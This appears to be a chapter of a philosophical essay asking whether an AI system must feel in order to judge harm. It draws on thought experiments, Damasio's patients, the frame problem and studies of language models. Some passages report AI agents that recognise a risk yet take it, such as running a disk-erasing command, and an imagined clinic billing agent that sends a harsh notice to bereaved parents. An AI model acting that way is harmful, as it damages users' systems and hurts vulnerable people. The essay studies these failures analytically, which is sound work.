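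Some philosophers offer companies as a counterexample. People blame a firm for poisoning a river, so it seems to be a moral agent even though it feels nothing. Leffler (2023), in *Zombies incorporated*, argues that corporations are "zombie agents" that only mimic real ones, though he thinks we have practical reasons to keep holding them responsible to a limited extent. In any case, companies provide little evidence about whether judging how bad a harm is requires having felt it, because a firm's estimate of how badly poison hurts people comes from employees who have been ill.

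### Mary, and a scientist who has never felt pain

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision, but has never seen a colour. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind.

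Another imaginary scientist, Nora, has never had an unpleasant sensation or emotion of any kind. Unlike the pain-insensitive patients, she has never felt fear or sadness either. She knows every nerve pathway involved in pain, has read thousands of patients' diaries, and knows what people have done to make pain stop. Then a surgeon corrects her condition, and she stubs her toe. If Mary learns something when she sees the tomato, Nora also learns something when she feels this pain. Véliz's third premise implies that until then Nora did not understand what it means to inflict pain.

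David Lewis, replying to Jackson in 1988, denied that Mary learns a new fact. He said that she gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience of red. If he is right, Nora already knew every fact about how bad pain is before she stubbed her toe.

But lacking an ability can also make someone less accurate. A person deaf from birth might know all the theory of harmony and still struggle to say whether an unusual chord will sound harsh, because she cannot imagine the sound. Véliz's moral lab depends on imagining pain, which Nora cannot do. To judge how much an unfamiliar injury hurts, she would have to reason from injuries she has read about, and we cannot learn from the thought experiment how accurate she would be.

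Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that people on both sides of the debate assume that Mary has the concept of red before she leaves the room. She argues that there is likewise a third-person concept of pain, which we use when somebody else is hurt, and that a being could have it without having felt pain. Such a being would know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad.

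The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but he says she could not grasp the connection between a colour and a mood, because that connection depends on how the colour looks. Semler replies that the woman can learn that blue calms people. She might also work out that red goes with anger because people associate it with fire and blood.

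### What would the painless scientist get wrong?

If Nora doesn't know how bad pain is until she first feels it by stubbing her toe, we would expect her to make some mistake before then. Suppose a man comes into hospital with a kidney stone, and Nora predicts that he will be unable to lie still, may vomit, and will rate his pain near the top of the scale. She ranks a kidney stone as worse than a sprained wrist, and a sprained wrist as worse than a paper cut. If there is only one dose of morphine, she gives it to the man with the stone. If she always did as well as a good doctor who had once had a kidney stone, her lack of experience would not make her predictions any worse.

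Semler cites Lidal Dror, who makes a similar distinction about oppression. An outsider may not know exactly what an oppressed person's pain feels like, but Dror thinks what matters most is that the person was hurt, and perhaps how much.

A defender of Véliz can object that how much a pain hurts is part of how it feels, so anyone who does not know the feeling cannot know the amount. But we can often learn an amount without having the sensation that usually goes with it. Someone who had never felt warmth could use a thermometer to find out which of two baths was hotter. No instrument measures suffering, so Nora would have to rely on what people say, how they behave and what they would give up to avoid it.

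Patients often rate their pain from 0 to 10, but two people may give the same pain different ratings. A doctor who has had the same illness still cannot compare two patients' pain directly, because she has felt only her own. Behaviour helps observers judge pain in babies and animals, though adults can hide theirs.

Nora can learn how severe harms are, as well as their order, from the trade-offs people would make. Health economists ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. To use invented numbers, someone who thinks ten years with constant back pain are no better than seven healthy years is treating the pain as a loss of three-tenths of each year. This puts back pain on the same scale as an early death. If people would give up three years in ten to be rid of a pain, Nora can tell that it is more than a nuisance.

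Trade-offs can mislead too. A poor man may accept a dangerous job for less extra pay than a rich man would want, though an injury would hurt him just as much. Healthy people and patients also disagree about how bad an illness is, so Nora would have to decide whose answers to use. Having once had a headache would not solve these problems with the evidence.

People can also misjudge pains they have felt. In a 1993 study, Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for sixty seconds. In another trial, the same volunteers kept a hand in for thirty seconds longer, while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most of them chose to repeat the longer trial. Nora would have added up their moment-by-moment ratings and chosen the shorter one.

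Semler also questions how much a person's own pain helps her understand someone else's. A depressed person could fairly object if a friend claimed to understand depression because she had been sad. A man can understand that a woman's experience in the workplace matters morally without having had it. People can also understand why harming an octopus is wrong without having any idea what its suffering is like.

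As in the experiments on people, however, everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her case is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and what feeling a little pain would add. Véliz's own childbirth example makes this hard to answer. A person who has had only headaches must learn from others how much worse labour is. If their reports can teach her that, it is unclear why she would need to have felt any pain herself.

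Semler suggests a test of understanding, taken from the philosopher Alison Hills, that demands more than a correct ranking. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. The clinic's agent would have to explain why a final notice is worse for these parents than for an ordinary debtor, then apply that explanation to a couple who had lost a pregnancy. Semler thinks none of these abilities requires consciousness. But in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (completed in January 2025), she judged that existing AI systems had only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires.

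### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we cannot properly value some outcomes before we live through them. She discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Paul says that a childless woman cannot decide whether to have a child by comparing how good her life would be with and without one, because she does not know what being a parent will be like for her. Other parents' reports do not solve the problem, because people differ and because becoming a parent may change the preferences she is using to decide.

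This argument supports the idea that experience matters when judging how bad a harm is, but it applies to people as well as machines. If it extends to harms, a clerk who has never lost a child also lacks something when she judges how bad that loss is. If only people who had lived through a harm were allowed to judge it, most clerks would be ruled out, along with the software.

Paul is also discussing how a person should choose for herself, which differs from forecasting how other people will fare. A health service that wants to know how parenthood affects a thousand families can use an average and a range, and parents' reports can supply both. Those reports may still mislead, because a mother who loves her child may be unable to wish she had chosen otherwise, even if her life has become harder. A forecaster with children of her own would have the same difficulty.

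Experience of similar harms could be most useful for judging a harm that nobody has been through. Suppose a space agency wants to know how bad twenty years alone on a spacecraft would be. An official who has been lonely can start from her own loneliness and then read what prisoners and polar explorers have written about isolation, while Nora can only read those accounts. The pain-insensitive patients had trouble with the filmed accidents, which suggests that personal experience can help when other evidence is limited. But an official who enjoys solitude might badly underestimate the harm, and Nora might correct her.

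### Feeling and reason in moral judgement

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral judgement comes from feeling or from reason. *Sentimentalists* say it comes from feeling. Hume argued that when we examine a murder, we find motives, actions and their results, but we find the wrongness only when we turn to our own disapproval. The contemporary philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that to judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment against it, meaning a disposition to feel emotions such as anger or guilt.

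Shaun Nichols, a critic of simulation theory, thinks moral judgement combines rules with feelings. He thinks people treat a rule against hurting others as more serious than a rule about school uniform partly because suffering upsets them. In his experiments, people also saw spitting into a glass before drinking from it as more than a breach of convention. Those who were less easily disgusted were less inclined to see it that way.

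*Rationalists* who follow Immanuel Kant hold that reason can tell us what we ought to do whatever we feel. Kant describes a man whose own sorrows have left him with no sympathy for others, but who helps them anyway because it is his duty. Kant thinks this help has genuine moral worth.

If Prinz is right, Nora can't make a moral judgement of her own when she says that a cruel act is wrong, only report the judgements of people who have the sentiment. She might still rank harms correctly. This might even be easier if sentimentalism is true, because wrongness would then depend on human reactions, which she can study. Nichols's findings suggest that if she looked only at the rules, she could miss how differently people treat cruelty and a breach of the dress code. She could avoid this mistake by observing how people respond when someone breaks each rule.

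Rationalism seems to offer more to a machine, but Kant had doubts about reason without feeling. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers quotes a lecture in which Kant considered rational beings that could not feel pleasure or displeasure. Kant said they would know all objects "without being moved by them", so he allowed that they would have knowledge but denied that they would have a motive.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

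Chalmers describes beings much like these, which he calls *philosophical Vulcans* after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still have goals, such as advancing science or helping those around them. Chalmers uses them to argue that killing such a being would be seriously wrong, and does not discuss how well they would judge harm. They are still a hard case for Véliz, because a Vulcan doctor consciously sees the burn and hears the patient scream, and lacks only the feelings. Someone might blame an algorithm's supposed ignorance of pain on its having no experiences at all, but that explanation would not apply to the doctor.

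No known human is a Vulcan. Chalmers's nearest example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel pain and has little or no experience of suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of positive experiences, which a Vulcan would also lack.

Véliz's fourth premise implies that the Vulcan doctor cannot value a patient's relief. Chalmers thinks that she can, in some sense, because she may judge it important and act on that judgement. He also cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems, and that either can occur without the other. The philosopher David DeGrazia is more doubtful. He imagines angels who do what is right without feelings, and questions whether the words "values" and "aims" apply to them. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, finds both responses somewhat compelling.

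Declan Smithies, another critic of Chalmers, asks what could justify the Vulcan's actions. Her belief that relief is important justifies treating the patient only if she has good grounds for it, and Smithies holds that reasons for action ultimately come from affect. Chalmers replies that mathematical beliefs raise the same problem, since we cannot support every belief with another one. He thinks the familiar solutions, such as relying on basic intuitions or on how well our beliefs fit together, are also available for beliefs about value.

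The Vulcan doctor can give a simpler answer, at least about how bad a burn is. Her evidence comes from the patient, who says it is the worst pain he has ever felt and begs her to stop it. Even if Smithies is right that her reasons must come from affect, the affect can be the patient's. Anyone who is suffering may give evidence of how bad it is, although a baby or a fish gives far less than an adult who can describe the pain.

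## Does a reasoner need emotion to notice which effects matter?

Someone planning an action has a harder task than the Vulcan doctor, who has her burned patient in front of her. The action's effects have not happened yet, there are countless numbers of them, and nothing marks out the few that will hurt somebody. AI researchers encountered this problem in the 1960s, and some philosophers and neuroscientists think emotion helps people deal with it. If they are right, a machine without emotion could know everything about an action's effects and still fail to notice the one that matters.

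### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, named the *frame problem* in 1969. Planning programs at the time described the world in a list of statements and used logic to deduce what an action would change. They also needed statements about what the action would not change, such as that a blue block stays blue when a robot moves it. A program that kept track of 200 properties and had 50 kinds of action might need 10,000 such statements, nearly all of them trivial. A general rule that blue things stay blue would not work, because somebody might paint the block red.

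Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) describes it as the difficulty of explaining, without appealing to magic, how a system can respond to what is relevant in its present context. The best-known illustration is Daniel Dennett's story about three robots, from *Cognitive Wheels* (1984).

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is partway through another useless proof about the wheels when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, can label implications as irrelevant and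 ignore them. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

R1 fails the way the clinic's billing agent does when the date of death is in the record but the agent draws no conclusion from it. More knowledge would not necessarily help. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. R1D1 still has to find that fact among all the others before time runs out. Similarly, an agent using the clinic's formula could have a perfect P(*o* | *a*) for every outcome and still not know which outcomes to include in the sum.

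Dennett says he has no solution to offer, and he doesn't suggest emotion as one. He also thinks that people plan less well than they suppose. People moving a piano, for example, can get halfway down the stairs before they meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suggests that people stay out of trouble partly by remembering stories about others' mistakes and by checking their progress as they go, and a machine could do both.

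### De Sousa's answer

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions let a reasoner ignore irrelevant facts without first examining them, which R2D1 could not do. Logic determines which conclusions follow from which premises, but not which premises to think about or when to stop. De Sousa argued that an emotion settles this by making some things salient. A frightened person looks for exits and ignores the wallpaper. Her fear has already narrowed what she attends to and which questions she asks, so she doesn't have to examine the wallpaper and judge it irrelevant.

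This would explain how people avoid the second and third robots' trouble. A clerk who opens the account and sees that the child died two weeks ago feels a jolt and stops thinking about the monthly average for days outstanding. The same mechanism can also direct attention to the wrong thing, as when Othello's jealousy leads him to treat a handkerchief as proof that his wife is unfaithful.

The difficulty with de Sousa's answer is that something has to trigger the emotion. R1 would not have been afraid of pulling the wagon unless it had first noticed that the bomb would come too, which is what it missed. Fearing an effect seems to require having already noticed it. A defender can reply that the trigger may be much cruder than a deduction. A person may feel uneasy about touching anything near a bomb before she works out what is wrong with the plan, and the unease makes her look again. This is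 a plausible account of how people notice such effects. But on this account, she detects the problem through a quick, learned association between bombs and trouble, and it isn't obvious that the association has to produce a feeling to direct attention.

Some rival answers leave emotion out. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought that a mind could store stereotyped situations, such as a birthday party, along with what normally happens in them and what deserves attention. Dennett objected that systems of this kind did well only while the world matched their stereotypes, and recovered badly when it did not. Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) discusses a later proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars. They suggested that many specialised processes work in the brain at once, each detecting its own sort of relevance, and compete to have their results broadcast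 to the rest, so no central reasoner has to go through the irrelevant facts one at a time. Emotion could help decide which results are broadcast, but the proposal does not depend on it.

### Damasio's patients

Much of the case for emotion rests on people with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Antonio Damasio's patient Elliot is the most famous. According to Time's *Glimpses of the Mind*, Elliot remained intelligent and had a wry sense of humour after surgeons removed a benign tumour. But he had trouble keeping appointments and making decisions, lost much of his savings in bad investments, and did not seem troubled by any of it.

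*Descartes' Error* (Damasio, 1994) describes how Elliot would stop in the middle of sorting documents and spend an afternoon considering whether to sort them by date, size or relevance to the case. His behavior looks much like R1D1's. In the laboratory, Elliot could think of many ways to handle an awkward social situation and say what would follow from each, but after one such session he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

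Damasio explained these difficulties with the *somatic marker hypothesis*, "somatic" meaning "of the body". It proposes that when a person experiences a good or bad outcome, the brain links that type of situation to the accompanying emotional state. When a similar situation comes up, the link reactivates some of that state, which marks an option as good or bad before the person has reasoned about it. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, says the markers reduce the options to a number that cost-benefit reasoning can manage. Without the markers, the options become "virtually equalized", and the person has to compare them all by logic, which is slow and error-prone.

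Damasio reported that the patients had a compromised ability to express emotion and to have feelings where one would expect them, but they were not emotionless. Their brain damage may also have impaired other functions, since naturally occurring lesions rarely affect only one. Their emotions and decisions deteriorated together, which suggests a connection, but it would take an experiment to show that one caused the other.

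### The card game

Damasio's group devised an experiment now called the *Iowa Gambling Task*. A player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and chooses cards from four decks, one at a time, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, which the player isn't told beforehand.

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties per 10 cards | Net per 10 cards | Pattern of penalties |
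|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 | More frequent, smaller |
| B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 | Rarer, larger |
| C | $50 | $250 | +$250 | More frequent, smaller |
| D | $50 | $250 | +$250 | Rarer, larger |

Decks A and B look attractive because they pay twice as much per card as C and D, but the player loses an average of 25 dollars per card from A and B and gains an average of 25 dollars per card from C and D.

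In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave the game to seven people with ventromedial damage, including E.V.R., whom readers generally take to be Elliot. They also tested nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 44 healthy people. Healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, then moved to C and D. The nine players with other brain damage did about as well. The ventromedial patients kept returning to A and B, and E.V.R. did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later.

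In a variant of the task that put the punishment first and the reward later, the patients seemed to respond more to the immediate punishment than to the later reward, so greed alone does not explain their choices. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were unresponsive to future consequences, whether good or bad. Other tests suggested that they could still picture those consequences as well as anyone. E.V.R., for example, solved social problems and ethical dilemmas normally when someone described them to him.

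The game became famous through *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), in which Bechara and the same group measured small changes in players' sweating, a sign of arousal, and paused the game at intervals to ask what players thought was going on. They reported that healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat more when about to choose from a bad one, before they could say which decks were good. The patients never developed this anticipatory response, and some kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones were bad.

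If this is right, healthy people get an emotional warning about a harmful action before they know it is harmful, which would be very close to what de Sousa had in mind. A machine without emotion would not get this warning.

### Did the players already know?

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the players had known more than they had said. The original questions were open-ended ("Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game"), and people often leave tentative ideas out of their answers to such questions. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, they had twenty students play the game and answer a more detailed questionnaire after the first twenty cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck, estimated what it would earn or lose on average, and named the one deck they would choose if they had to stay with it. Another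 twenty students answered the original questions.

Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997 when they asked the original questions. When they asked the detailed questions, nearly every student who was choosing well could also identify a better deck, and could usually give figures that justified the choice. The students' answers identified the better decks more reliably than their choice of cards did. The data behind the 1997 claim that people choose well before they know anything also fell short of statistical significance.

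The two teams scored good play differently. Decks A and B are better than C and D early on, because their penalties come later, so Maia and McClelland judged each choice by what that student had seen so far. In their reply to critics (Maia and McClelland, 2005), they also applied the original definition to their data. By the fiftieth card, at least 80 per cent of the students knew that the 50-dollar decks were the good ones. The 1997 players had begun to report a hunch at about the same point.

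Another possible explanation for the sweating is that decks A and B, besides being bad, have more variable outcomes. Maia and McClelland cite a study by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the more variable outcomes, and players sweated more before choosing from those. Perhaps the skin response reflects how much is at stake more than whether the choice is wise.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that emotional signals help reasoning whether or not the person is conscious of them and whatever else the person knows. They said the hypothesis had never been about unconscious knowledge. They regarded the patients as the main evidence, and asked why, if knowledge caused the sweating, patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat.

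The patients' choices may also have another explanation. Deck B pays 100 dollars nine times before its first penalty of 1,250, so a player has to break a habit that has been winning money. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that ventromedial patients had trouble with this sort of reversal in a much simpler task. When they reordered the cards so that A and B no longer looked good at the start, the patients' overall performance was indistinguishable from that of the controls. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the patients lacked the markers needed to tell good decks from bad. Bechara and colleagues replied that breaking a habit itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland thought that a direct connection from the damaged region to deeper areas involved in choosing actions could stop the habit without involving bodily states.

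Maia and McClelland claimed only to have shown that the evidence did not require the hypothesis, not to have refuted it. In a 2006 review, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence came to a similar view. They found the theory elegant but thought it needed more empirical support, and they noted how much of the evidence came from one card game.

Whoever won this argument, the game hardly tests noticing, because the experimenters have already picked out what matters, the gains and losses, and announce them in dollars after every card. Players don't have to spot a relevant detail for themselves, such as the wagon or the date-of-death field among hundreds of others. The most striking patients could say which decks were bad and chose them anyway, so they had noticed what mattered. They failed at the step from knowing to acting, which λ represents in the clinic formula. Elliot's afternoon with the documents,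 though only an anecdote, is better evidence about noticing than anything he did with the cards.

The absence of emotion can also help. Bechara and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that the patients make better decisions than other people in certain tasks. Damasio tells of a patient who drove to the hospital on an icy road, calmly following the correct procedure for a skid while another driver panicked and braked. The same patient then spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment.

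### Emotion as a value function

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took the case as a clue to what AI systems lack. When Patel asked what the machine learning equivalent of emotion would be, Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing".

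In symbols, a value function's estimate of future reward is:

V(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … | *s*]

Here *s* is the situation, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at each later step, and E means the average over the ways things could go. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A system can learn these estimates by comparing each one with what comes next:

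δ = *r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*)

where *s*′ is the new situation and δ (delta) measures how much better or worse things look than they did a moment ago. Sutskever's example is losing a piece in chess. Say that a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and γ is 1. The program's position was worth 0.6, and after a careless move it is worth 0.2. No reward has arrived yet, so δ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The program can learn at once that the move was bad, without playing on to checkmate.

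A very simple system of this sort can learn to avoid the bad decks, even if it is only a few lines of code that nobody would say has gut feelings. Suppose it keeps an estimate of each deck's payoff, starting at zero, and moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the result after every card. Nine straight wins of 100 raise the estimate for deck B to about 61. The tenth card pays 100 but costs 1,250, which lowers the estimate to about −60, so the system switches to another deck.

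Sutskever claimed less than the patient's story suggests. He thought ordinary training on text might produce a value function, though he did not find this obvious. Later in the interview he said that anything one can do with a value function one can do without, "just more slowly". So a value function is useful, in the sense used earlier, but not necessary. He was talking about how quickly a system learns. If decisions were also slower, that would be more serious, since slowness was the only fault of Dennett's second robot. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview with Ilya Sutskever* takes the patient as an example of robustness, because so much of him kept working after he lost his emotions.

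A value function can flag effects that matter, under certain conditions. Suppose the clinic's agent has one that takes in the whole account record and scores an ordinary overdue account at 70, but the same account with a recent date of death at −300. The drop would make the agent stop and look before it had reasoned about grief, much as the jolt does for the clerk. This works only if the function receives the date and past cases with such dates ended in low rewards. If the designers rewarded only money recovered, the date might leave the score unchanged, or even raise it. The function learns to flag whatever its reward makes important, so noticing is less independent of caring than the division into five separate abilities suggests.

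### Felt, functional or only learned?

Damasio's theory gives little support to the claim that noticing requires *felt* affect. He holds that markers can work unconsciously and that people make many daily decisions without feelings. He also allows an "as if" loop, in which the brain represents a bodily state that the body is not in, and he thinks people may use this loop more often than the body itself. Stewart, who takes the racing heart to be part of the fear, could not easily accept such a loop. If an unfelt signal that bypasses the body is enough in people, it is hard to see why a machine would need more to notice an effect.

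It is less clear whether the argument supports functional affect or only learned evaluation. Many systems use a value function in training and then discard it, so it no longer guides their actions once they are in use. Damasio's markers, by contrast, interrupt a person, strengthen attention and working memory, and affect whatever the person is thinking about. A system whose evaluation did all this while it acted would have functional affect as defined here. Elliot's difficulties suggest that this sort of evaluation is valuable to a creature that has to act quickly in an uncertain world, but they don't rule out other mechanisms. The stereotypes, checklists and parallel processes described above are all possible alternatives.

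### Do language models overlook what they know?

For decades the frame problem was a standard reason to doubt that computers would ever have common sense. Language models have weakened that reason considerably. If asked what happens when someone pulls a wagon carrying a battery and a bomb out of a room, a model will point out that the bomb comes too. Dennett's story is well known and was very likely in the training text, but models also handle new cases without working through irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls. One reason may be that people seldom write about wall colour when there is a bomb in the room. Training on their writing teaches a model what people find worth mentioning, and people's emotions presumably helped determine that, as they did in the clinic's manual. The model can therefore notice which effects matter without being afraid itself, but it isn't a clear example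 of doing so without emotion having played any part in how it learned to.

Answering a question about a wagon is easier than pulling one, because the question directs attention to the wagon. A fairer test would compare what a model says when asked about a risk with what it does when that risk comes up unannounced during a task. Yuzhi Tang and colleagues made nearly this comparison in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025). They asked language models whether certain actions were dangerous, such as running a command that erases a computer's disk. They also showed the models records of an agent at work and asked them to spot the same risks. Finally, they had the models act as agents in situations where those risks arose.

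The models passed more than 98 per cent of the tests when asked direct questions. Their performance dropped by over 23 per cent when they had to recognise the risks in a record of events. When they had to act, they avoided the risky action in fewer than 26 per cent of the tests. More capable models and models trained to reason at length showed the same pattern. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but a lack of information does not explain a gap this large.

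This could still be either of two failures. An agent that erases the disk may never have considered what the command would do, like R1, or it may have considered it and carried on, like the patients with the cards. The drop on the records suggests a failure to notice, since there the models had nothing to gain by overlooking a risk. The further drop when they acted could reflect both failures. Tang and colleagues also tried adding a separate check, in which one step restated the situation in more general terms and a language model then reviewed each proposed action. This cut risky actions by about 55 per cent. The check made the system consider a question the agent had not considered, without adding any affect, and in many cases this seems to have been all that was missing.

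Other language models have behaved more like Damasio's patients. Thomas Schmied and colleagues, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), tested fairly small models on games where, as with the four decks, the player has to discover which option pays best. In one analysis, 87 per cent of the model's written reasoning was correct, but even then it more often took the option that had looked best so far than the one it had calculated it should take. Further training with rewards narrowed the gap.

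Sutskever described a more familiar case to Patel, in which a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and the fix introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model agrees, then brings back the first bug. Sutskever guessed that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded, but he also suggested that companies train them too closely on the kinds of problems that appear in tests. Neither explanation involves emotion, although de Sousa would expect a single-minded agent to do badly.

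A defender of emotion can point out that the clerk has a real advantage, because she knows when to stop without being told, whereas somebody had to add the check. Asking "who could this hurt?" before one letter goes out takes little time, and a language model can usually answer sensibly. But an agent that takes thousands of small steps in an afternoon cannot examine each at length without ending up like R1D1, so it needs a quick way to tell which steps deserve a second look. A learned signal might provide that without any feeling, but it would have to work on the steps that did not look dangerous to the people who trained it.

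## How well do AI systems predict human feelings and reactions?

Experiments on people could not remove the predictor's own feelings. Language models may come closer to being predictors without feelings. They learned about people from text, including many accounts of what happened to someone and how that person reacted, and nobody has shown that they feel anything. Poor predictions of people's feelings would fit the view that a predictor has to feel, but anyone who holds that view would need to explain accurate ones.

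### Emotional intelligence tests

In 2024, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues reported that language models judged the emotions of characters in short scenarios much as people did. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports results from five tests that psychologists had designed for people. One item asks what Alfonso is most likely to feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace, and the correct choice among joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness is relief. Six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, took each test ten times around the end of 2024. The human scores came from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly on students.

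| What the test asks for | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| The two emotions in a longer description | 85% | 67% |
| The best response to someone's bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| Helpful ways to think about one's own setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| The right way to treat an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81 per cent and the people 56. The same paper reports newer results from British and American adults, who scored 68, 54 and 54 per cent on the three tests they took in full (the second, fourth and fifth in the table), so weak student samples do not explain the difference.

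Alfonso's test comes closest to foresight because it involves predicting how someone will feel about a described event. The longer descriptions include details such as a racing heart or a wish that the moment would last, so a reader only has to recognise a feeling that is already present.

The 78 per cent score measures agreement with a psychological theory about which situations produce which emotions, because the test's correct answers came from that theory and not from people reporting how they felt. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes another study in which people rated the plausibility of some of a model's "wrong" answers, and some of these turned out to be reasonable readings of the situation.

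A more damaging objection is that the models may have memorised the answers, since the full item lists for three of the tests are online. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new items with an answer key that people agreed with about as often as the original keys, which a system that had only memorised old answers could not have done. Schlegel and colleagues had it write these items for all five tests, after correcting the mistakes it had made on the originals. They gave both versions to 467 people, who on average agreed with ChatGPT-4's key 63 per cent of the time and with the original keys 62 per cent of the time. Another 434 people compared the new scenarios with the old ones, and the researchers concluded that the model had not simply paraphrased them.

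*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts these results with those from EmoBench, a 2024 test of understanding and applying emotions on which models fell well short of people. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that a model's answers to questions like Alfonso's changed when it had stored information about its user, although the right answer does not depend on who is asking. The clinic's agent might therefore predict the parents' reaction differently depending on what information it has stored about the clinic's manager.

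### Forecasting experiments

Experiments provide a better check than an answer key because they record what people actually did or said. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In each, some people read one message, others read a different one, and researchers compared their answers. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 play the part of many different Americans reading each message, and took the difference between the average answers as its forecast. The forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and equalled or beat those of human forecasters. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330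 participants, and many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive each other. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is an older model trained on the same kind of material, but it lacked whatever GPT-4 used to make its forecasts.

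The most recent forecasts come from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the published plans of economics experiments and asked them to forecast the results. She used only papers whose findings first appeared after each model's training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, the median error over 862 forecasts was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ on the outcome). On an exam where pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 20, that is about one mark.

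Most effects in economics are small too, so a forecaster who always predicts "no effect" will rarely be far off, and it is fairer to compare the models with simple rules. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, about two-fifths lower than the 0.035 from predicting the average effect in the other papers. Always predicting zero gave an error of 0.040. The models also gave wider ranges for the effects that proved harder to predict. Vivalt did not compare the models with human forecasters on these studies, and most of the outcomes were economic. Still, her design makes it unlikely that memorised results explain the models' accuracy.

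Anyone choosing between two actions needs to know how much difference the choice makes, and a model can describe people realistically but get that wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the bereaved parents' anger would be 8 out of 10 after the blunt notice and 3 after a gentle one. A model that predicts 6 and 1 is off by two points both times but gets the difference of 5 right. Another that predicts 7 and 4 is closer both times but puts the difference at 3. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found this pattern in data on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Methods that matched people's answers about equally well differed greatly in how well they predicted the effect of an intervention, and choosing the method with the most realistic answers could make those predictions less accurate.

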